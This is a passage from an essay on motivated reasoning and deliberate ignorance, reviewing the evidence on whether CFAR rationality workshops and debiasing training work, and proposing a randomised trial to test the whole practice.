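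This can even feel admirable. One reader of Kuhn's essay said they had refused painkillers to find out whether they could endure the pain, because "Picking the hard thing is the noble thing!" The researcher would be doing something similar if she withdrew the paper at nine o'clock, before counting anyone. She would feel brave, but she might be retracting a sound result. By the selective skeptic test, she shouldn't accept a remark like her colleague's as proof that the script was wrong if she wouldn't accept one as proof that it was fine.

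Rumination is a different kind of excess, in which a person keeps going over the question without getting closer to an answer. Kuhn points out that someone who keeps asking whether to leave a job or a partner may stop investing in the job or the relationship. He suggests setting aside a day or two to weigh the question and take advice, then deciding whether to leave or stay. Someone who decides to stay would then stop thinking about leaving until they have a lot of new information.

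Some people can't stop re-examining a question even when they have a rule for stopping. *Scrupulosity* is a persistent, excessive fear of having done something wrong, and it can be part of obsessive-compulsive disorder. For someone with scrupulosity, more checking can make the doubt worse. In 2003 the psychologists Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt had people repeatedly check a virtual gas stove. Their memory of the last check stayed accurate, but they trusted it less. Someone who recognises this pattern in themselves would do better to see a therapist than to learn more ways of questioning themselves.

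Yudkowsky warns that sometimes no evidence can overcome a suspicion of rationalization, and this applies to people without a disorder too. One reader of the Center for Applied Rationality post recommended always assuming you are rationalizing until you can prove you aren't. The reader had been a vegetarian for eight years and, as an exercise, listed possible hidden motives for thinking vegetarianism is good, such as wanting to be consistent and enjoying the moral high ground. Another reader worried that this would only make people better at inventing bad reasons.

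The list may well be accurate, but it can't show whether eating meat is wrong, and it has no natural end. The reader could just as easily have listed motives for the opposite view, beginning with convenience. If the researcher tries to prove that her motives are pure, each proof will be open to the same suspicion. She might wonder whether she chose pupil numbers as her criterion because she expected them to give a low count. That is fair to ask once, and she can settle it by letting the statistician choose a criterion independently. The researcher's motives then no longer affect the count.

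### When it is reasonable not to look

In 2016 Ralph Hertwig and Christoph Engel described *deliberate ignorance*, a conscious choice not to seek or use information. They argued that it can protect people from distress or regret, keep a novel's ending a surprise, and make decisions fairer, as when an orchestra puts a screen in front of the musicians at an audition. But a person can also use it to escape responsibility. For six months the researcher wasn't deliberately ignorant in this sense, because she never decided not to look.

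Trimmer, McElreath and colleagues, in *The Zoo of Models of Deliberate Ignorance*, note that standard economic models can't explain choosing ignorance when information is free to get and use. If what you learn doesn't help, you can still do what you would have done anyway, so looking can't make your decision worse. But this argument covers only the effect on the decision. If no answer would change what you do, and one would make you miserable, you could be better off not looking.

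*Uncertainty about paternity* (2024) makes this kind of argument for men who don't want to know whether they are their children's biological fathers, a preference shared by most men in the two countries it studied. It suggests that they are avoiding the regret of learning that they aren't, and that their choice protects the children and the family. That is a reasonable defence for a man who will love and support the child whatever the test shows, but it is weaker if the child will one day need an accurate medical history. How common the preference is doesn't settle whether it is justified.

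People who avoid learning how their choices affect others are harder to defend. In a common experiment, people divide money between themselves and someone else, and can find out for free what each option would do for the other person. Some don't look, and they then choose more selfishly. The usual explanation is that they want the money without seeming selfish. *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making* (2026) finds that other motives play a part, so it would be unfair to assume that everyone who doesn't look has this one, though the other person may lose the money whatever the motive.

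Ignoring information about vaccines can affect other people as well as the person who ignores it. *COVID-19 vaccine refusal is driven by deliberate ignorance and cognitive distortions* (2024) recorded how much of the evidence participants looked at (all, some or none) before deciding about a vaccine. Unlike someone who declines a test for an incurable disease, they had to make a decision to which the evidence was directly relevant.

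The researcher has no such excuse for leaving the script closed, because she can fix an error and other people rely on her figures. For someone with a better reason not to look, the main risk is that "I decided not to find out" gradually turns into "it's probably fine". People who decline a test for Huntington's can guard against this by planning their savings around the risk they already know about.

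## Whether training in these methods works

These methods helped the tutoring researcher, but she is an invented example. A course in them could help a real person in three ways. They might notice more of their reactions, say six a month instead of two. They might reason differently, for instance by opening a script on the day someone questions it. And their beliefs might become more accurate, so that when they are 90% sure of something, they are right about nine times in ten.

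Training could make someone better at noticing her emotional reactions, better at checking her reasoning when they occur, or more accurate, and she could get any of these benefits without the others. She can notice every emotional reaction and still change the subject. She can check her work after every criticism and become so quick to doubt herself that she withdraws sound results. She can also become more accurate without noticing her reactions at all, by always having a statistician check her work. Most of the evidence about the practice as a whole comes from the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), and very little of it concerns accuracy.

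### What CFAR learned from readers and classes

In 2013 CFAR asked its readers how often they noticed their minds flinching away from a thought. Their answers don't measure noticing very well. Respondents had chosen to read about such habits and to answer a survey about them, so they probably noticed more flinches than most people do, or believed they did. They couldn't report the flinches they had missed, and a single survey can't show whether practice had changed anyone.

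CFAR also collected reactions to particular classes. Owen (2017), who was a mentor at one workshop, writes in *CFAR Workshop Review* that the classes on looking into unpleasant feelings were perhaps the most valuable part of the curriculum. In the discussion below the review, CFAR's Dan Keys reported that about 65% of participants in the hour-long Focusing class returned an optional form, and 60% of those rated their experience of a "felt shift" at 6 or more out of 10. That is 39% of the class, assuming nobody else felt one. So a good share of beginners felt something change within an hour, but the form couldn't show whether they had understood their feelings correctly.

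The instructor who created "Againstness" recalls that participants regularly ranked it among the workshop's best classes, and that almost none could remember what it was about. He sees this as a sign of success, because he wanted people to learn with their bodies more than with words. He may be right, since people can ride a bicycle without being able to explain how. But participants would probably also rate a relaxing hour in a crowded schedule highly, and it is hard to use a technique at the right moment if you can't remember what it is for.

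Drawing a four-cell table of beliefs and facts got a worse reception. When the Center for Applied Rationality tried the exercise in a class, it "didn't work very well". The staff guessed that people hadn't understood its purpose or when they would use it, or that it failed because it wasn't a group activity. Several staff members still used the table themselves. A method can therefore help the people who developed it and be very hard to teach, so readers should be cautious about every technique in this field that is based on its inventor's experience. The staff's instincts about teaching weren't reliable either. They all expected their highest-rated suggestion for another class to succeed, but the audience didn't like it.

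CFAR did at least try these exercises out, but its handbook says it has no formal research on bucket errors. CFAR's *Applied Rationality Workshops* web page reports that past participants give an average of 9.2 out of 10 when asked whether they are glad they came. That score is high, but it measures satisfaction, which is not one of the three outcomes.

### A year after the workshop

The most careful study of CFAR's workshops is by its researcher Dan Keys. Keys (2015), in *2015 Longitudinal Study*, surveyed 196 people about a week before they attended a four-day workshop and 135 of them again about a year later. Here are some of the results, with the outcome that each comes closest to measuring:

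| Measure | Change (standard deviations) | Statistically significant? | Closest outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes | None |
| Emotions help more than they hinder | 0.41 | Yes | Noticing, loosely |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes | None |
| How often people find a technique that helps them | 0.34 | Yes | None |
| General self-efficacy (confidence in solving problems) | 0.16 | Yes | None |
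| Talked last week about a possible bias of their own | 0.17 | No | Noticing |
| Solved a logic puzzle | 0.19 | No | Reasoning |

In the puzzle, Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George isn't. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The answer is yes. If Anne is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she isn't, Jack, who is married, is looking at her. Most people answer that they can't tell, because they aren't told whether Anne is married. Half the participants got this question before the workshop, and 34% of them solved it. The other half got it afterwards, and 43% solved it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

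Keys also tested for three well-known biases, including overconfidence. He found no clear sign of any of them in his participants, even before the workshop, so he couldn't tell whether the workshop reduced them. None of the test questions had an answer that anyone would fear. Keys says the study did not focus on the accuracy of people's beliefs.

The improvements in the upper rows may be real, but the workshop may have had little to do with them. The study had no comparison group, and nearly all the results were self-reported. Keys trusts the result about emotions less, because the workshop teaches that emotions are useful and participants may have learned which answer sounds better.

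Keys dealt well with some of the other problems. If the people who never answered the second survey hadn't changed, the true effects would be only 69% as large, and the gain in work satisfaction would fall from 0.36 to 0.25. But when CFAR chased up people from the last two workshops until 42 out of 48 had replied, the average improvement was the same as in the whole sample. The gap between the two surveys ranged from about six months to well over a year, and people with longer gaps had improved no more than people with shorter ones. This counts against the idea that participants were steadily getting better anyway, but it doesn't rule out that they had signed up at a low point and recovered within six months. Keys asked five colleagues whether people tend to arrive at a high or low point, and their guesses averaged near the middle.

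In 2012, CFAR ran a small randomised trial, admitting 15 applicants at random and using 17 others as a comparison group. A year later, those who had attended showed no visible gains in income, happiness or exercise, but they scored higher on brief measures of self-efficacy and emotional stability. Keys warns that the trial had few people and many measures, which makes false positives likely. With groups this small, a difference must be about one standard deviation for a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is more than twice the largest change in the table.

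The trial also included CFAR's most direct attempt to measure reasoning. Before the workshop, staff interviewed applicants about intellectual topics and scored how well they thought. The scores were unreliable and took a lot of work, so CFAR never repeated the interviews. Dan Keys later wrote that no definitive measure of rationality exists or is likely to exist soon, and that he uses personality and well-being scales mainly to check that the workshop has some effect. That is a sensible use, but a workshop could make people more confident and cheerful without making them any better at facing bad news.

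### The workshops since 2025

After a break of about five years, CFAR announced two pilot workshops, one in California in November 2025 and one near Austin in January 2026. It later announced another for 30 September to 4 October 2026. About two thirds of the material is from the old curriculum, including trigger-action plans. The new ideas include "surprise logs", in which people record when their own actions or reactions surprise them. This is similar to tallying flinches, and has the advantage that people don't have to decide what caused the surprise.

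CFAR is more modest about its evidence than it used to be. In a fundraising post at the end of 2025, it says that randomised trials haven't verified most of its material, and in its relaunch announcement it asks readers what data it should collect. It plans more teaching about forming true beliefs and less pure introspection. The favourite activity in the November exit survey was "Questing", in which one person works on whatever they like for about ten minutes while another helps. Questing may well be useful, but its popularity doesn't show whether participants now notice their reactions.

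*My experience of the 2025 CFAR Workshop* is a participant's mostly favourable account of the Austin workshop. Talking to instructors saved the writer at least 20 hours of research work. In one class, the writer realised that they had been judging how happy other people were by imagining their own mind in the same situation. This is a change in reasoning, but the evidence for it is one person's own report.

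The same post compares Keys's figure for work satisfaction, 0.36, with the effect of antidepressants, about 0.3. A commenter pointed out that the two numbers measure different things. If patients on a drug improve by 1.1 standard deviations and patients on a placebo by 0.8, the drug's effect is the difference, 0.3. Keys had no placebo group to subtract, so his figure is equivalent to the 1.1. The writer agreed, and suggested comparing workshop participants with people who attend other gatherings of the same community. This would help separate the effect of what CFAR teaches from the pleasure of spending four days with like-minded people.

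Nobody has measured the risks properly either. CFAR tells people with a history of mania or psychosis that they probably shouldn't attend, or should at least ask their psychiatrist first. Duncan Sabien, who wrote the handbook and left CFAR in 2019, recommends against the new workshops altogether because he doesn't trust some of the staff to put participants' interests first. He says this didn't seem to be a problem for more than 95% of past participants. He gives few details, so outsiders can't easily judge whether he is right. An average satisfaction score wouldn't reveal harm to one person in twenty, and people who had a bad time are probably less likely to answer a survey a year later.

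### Better evidence for some of the parts

Researchers have tested if-then plans far more thoroughly than anything else in the practice. In *The When and How of Planning* (2024), Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer combined 642 tests and found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when people were motivated and had rehearsed them, which supports CFAR's advice to practise.

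The results are weaker outside the laboratory. Milkman and colleagues (2011) sent employees a reminder about free flu vaccinations. Of those who received only the reminder, 33% got vaccinated, compared with 37% of those whose reminder also prompted them to write down a date and time. Carrera and colleagues (2018) had gym members plan their visits for the next two weeks, but these members came no more often than others.

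These studies measure whether people do what they planned, so they bear on the second outcome only if the plan is to reason differently. Henderson, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) came closer to testing this, finding that people who had planned how to respond to disappointing feedback were more willing to abandon a failing strategy. But a plan will strengthen whatever response it contains. In a 2009 study by Schweiger Gallo and colleagues, people who were afraid of spiders planned to ignore any spider they saw, and pictures of spiders then upset them less, which is close to practising avoidance. If the tutoring researcher planned only to stay calm whenever someone criticised her work, she might get better at avoiding the scripts instead of checking them.

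The effects may also fade. Lai and colleagues (2016) tested nine brief ways of reducing automatic racial preferences on more than 6,000 people, including one that used if-then plans. All nine worked immediately, but none still worked a few hours or days later. Automatic preferences are different from emotional reactions, and the participants didn't practise for weeks, but teachers who test people only on the last afternoon of a course could easily miss similar fading.

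Some training against bias has longer-lasting effects. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people to play a computer game or watch a video. In one game, players searched for a missing neighbour, made judgments that invited common biases, and then received feedback on their mistakes. That game covered the bias blind spot and confirmation bias, the habit of looking mainly for evidence that fits what one already thinks. Across two experiments, the games reduced each bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced each bias by at least 19% at both times.

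The researchers compared the games with the videos rather than with no training. They measured bias with written problems, so the change they found was in how people reasoned on tests. The blind spot score calls for some caution, because people who have just learned that everybody underestimates their own bias can tell which answers would seem modest.

*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested one of these games with 290 graduate students. As part of their courses, the students worked on a business case about whether a racing team should race after a series of engine failures. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*. The failures alone show no clear pattern, so students need to ask about the races in which the engine held. The timetable determined whether students played the game before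 or after working on the case, and nobody told them that the two were connected. Students who played the game first were 29% less likely to choose to race, which was the inferior decision.

This is impressive for such short training, because nothing reminded the students to watch for bias. But assigning students by timetable isn't quite random, and the study measured only one decision. Korteling and colleagues (2021) found only 12 studies that tested whether the effects of such training last at least two weeks or carry over to other situations, and only one of those tested whether they carry over.

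The best evidence on whether training improves accuracy comes from forecasting. *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) describes four years of tournaments in which thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of world events. Some received less than an hour of training in probability and common biases. Their forecasts were 6% to 11% more accurate than an untrained comparison group's, as measured by the *Brier score*. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event occurs and 0.64 if it doesn't.

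So brief training can make people more accurate, and the gain can last for months. But the forecasters mostly had no strong wish for one answer, and neither did the students with the racing case. Trials of mindfulness and self-affirmation did use unwelcome information, but mostly measured whether people would look at it or accept it. No trial covered here has tested whether training people to use fear as a signal makes them more accurate on questions they are afraid of.

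### A trial of the whole practice

Such a trial would be difficult but not impossible. The first requirement is to recruit people who all want the training and assign them to courses by lot, so that enthusiasm is equal in every group. There should be three courses, equally long and taught by equally keen instructors:

- The full practice: noticing reactions, finding what is feared, planning a line of retreat and re-examining the question.
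- Rules only: writing down every criticism and checking it by a method chosen in advance, with no attention to feelings.
- Something useful but unrelated, such as giving better talks.

The third course shows how much people improve just from spending four days among friendly people and expecting to improve. The second course matters even more, because if people who follow rules like Darwin's do as well as people who watch their feelings, there is little reason to teach the harder method of watching feelings.

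The task needs questions that have known answers and that participants care about. The participants could be young researchers who each analyse a fresh set of data and present the result under their own name to senior people in their field. The organisers built the data, so they know where an analysis is likely to go wrong. A reviewer sends each participant ten objections, of which five are right and five are plausible but wrong, and the participant estimates the probability that each is right. Each participant also judges ten objections to a stranger's analysis.

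Brier scores, where lower is better, would penalise both kinds of mistake. If half the objections are right, a defensive person who gives each one a 20% chance of being right scores 0.34 on average, and so does a person who has learned to doubt everything and says 80% each time. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who says 80% for the right objections and 20% for the wrong ones scores 0.04. A course that only taught people to doubt everything would therefore not improve their scores. If the full practice works as its teachers believe, it should help more with people's own analyses than with the stranger's, where they have little to fear.

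The organisers can measure the other two outcomes during the same task. A computer can record whether participants open the relevant part of their script, and whether they check again only after bad news. Noticing is harder to measure because people have limited insight into their own thinking. Participants could press a key whenever they feel an urge to dismiss an objection, and the organisers could check whether they handled those objections worse than the rest. If they didn't, the urge would be a weak sign of motivated reasoning.

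The organisers should repeat all this six months later, with new data and no mention of the course. Participants would have to agree at the start that they might be tested without notice. The organisers should publish their planned analysis beforehand and ask about distress and other harms as carefully as about benefits.

The trial needs about 175 people in each group at the end to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two courses. If 31% drop out, as in Keys's study, it must start with about 254 per group, or 762 in all. At 25 people per workshop, that is around 30 workshops, half as many as CFAR ran between 2012 and early 2020. People who attend the same workshop also influence one another, so the trial would need even more people. A short online course would be a cheaper place to start, since the game and the forecasting lessons each had measurable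 effects without anyone traveling.
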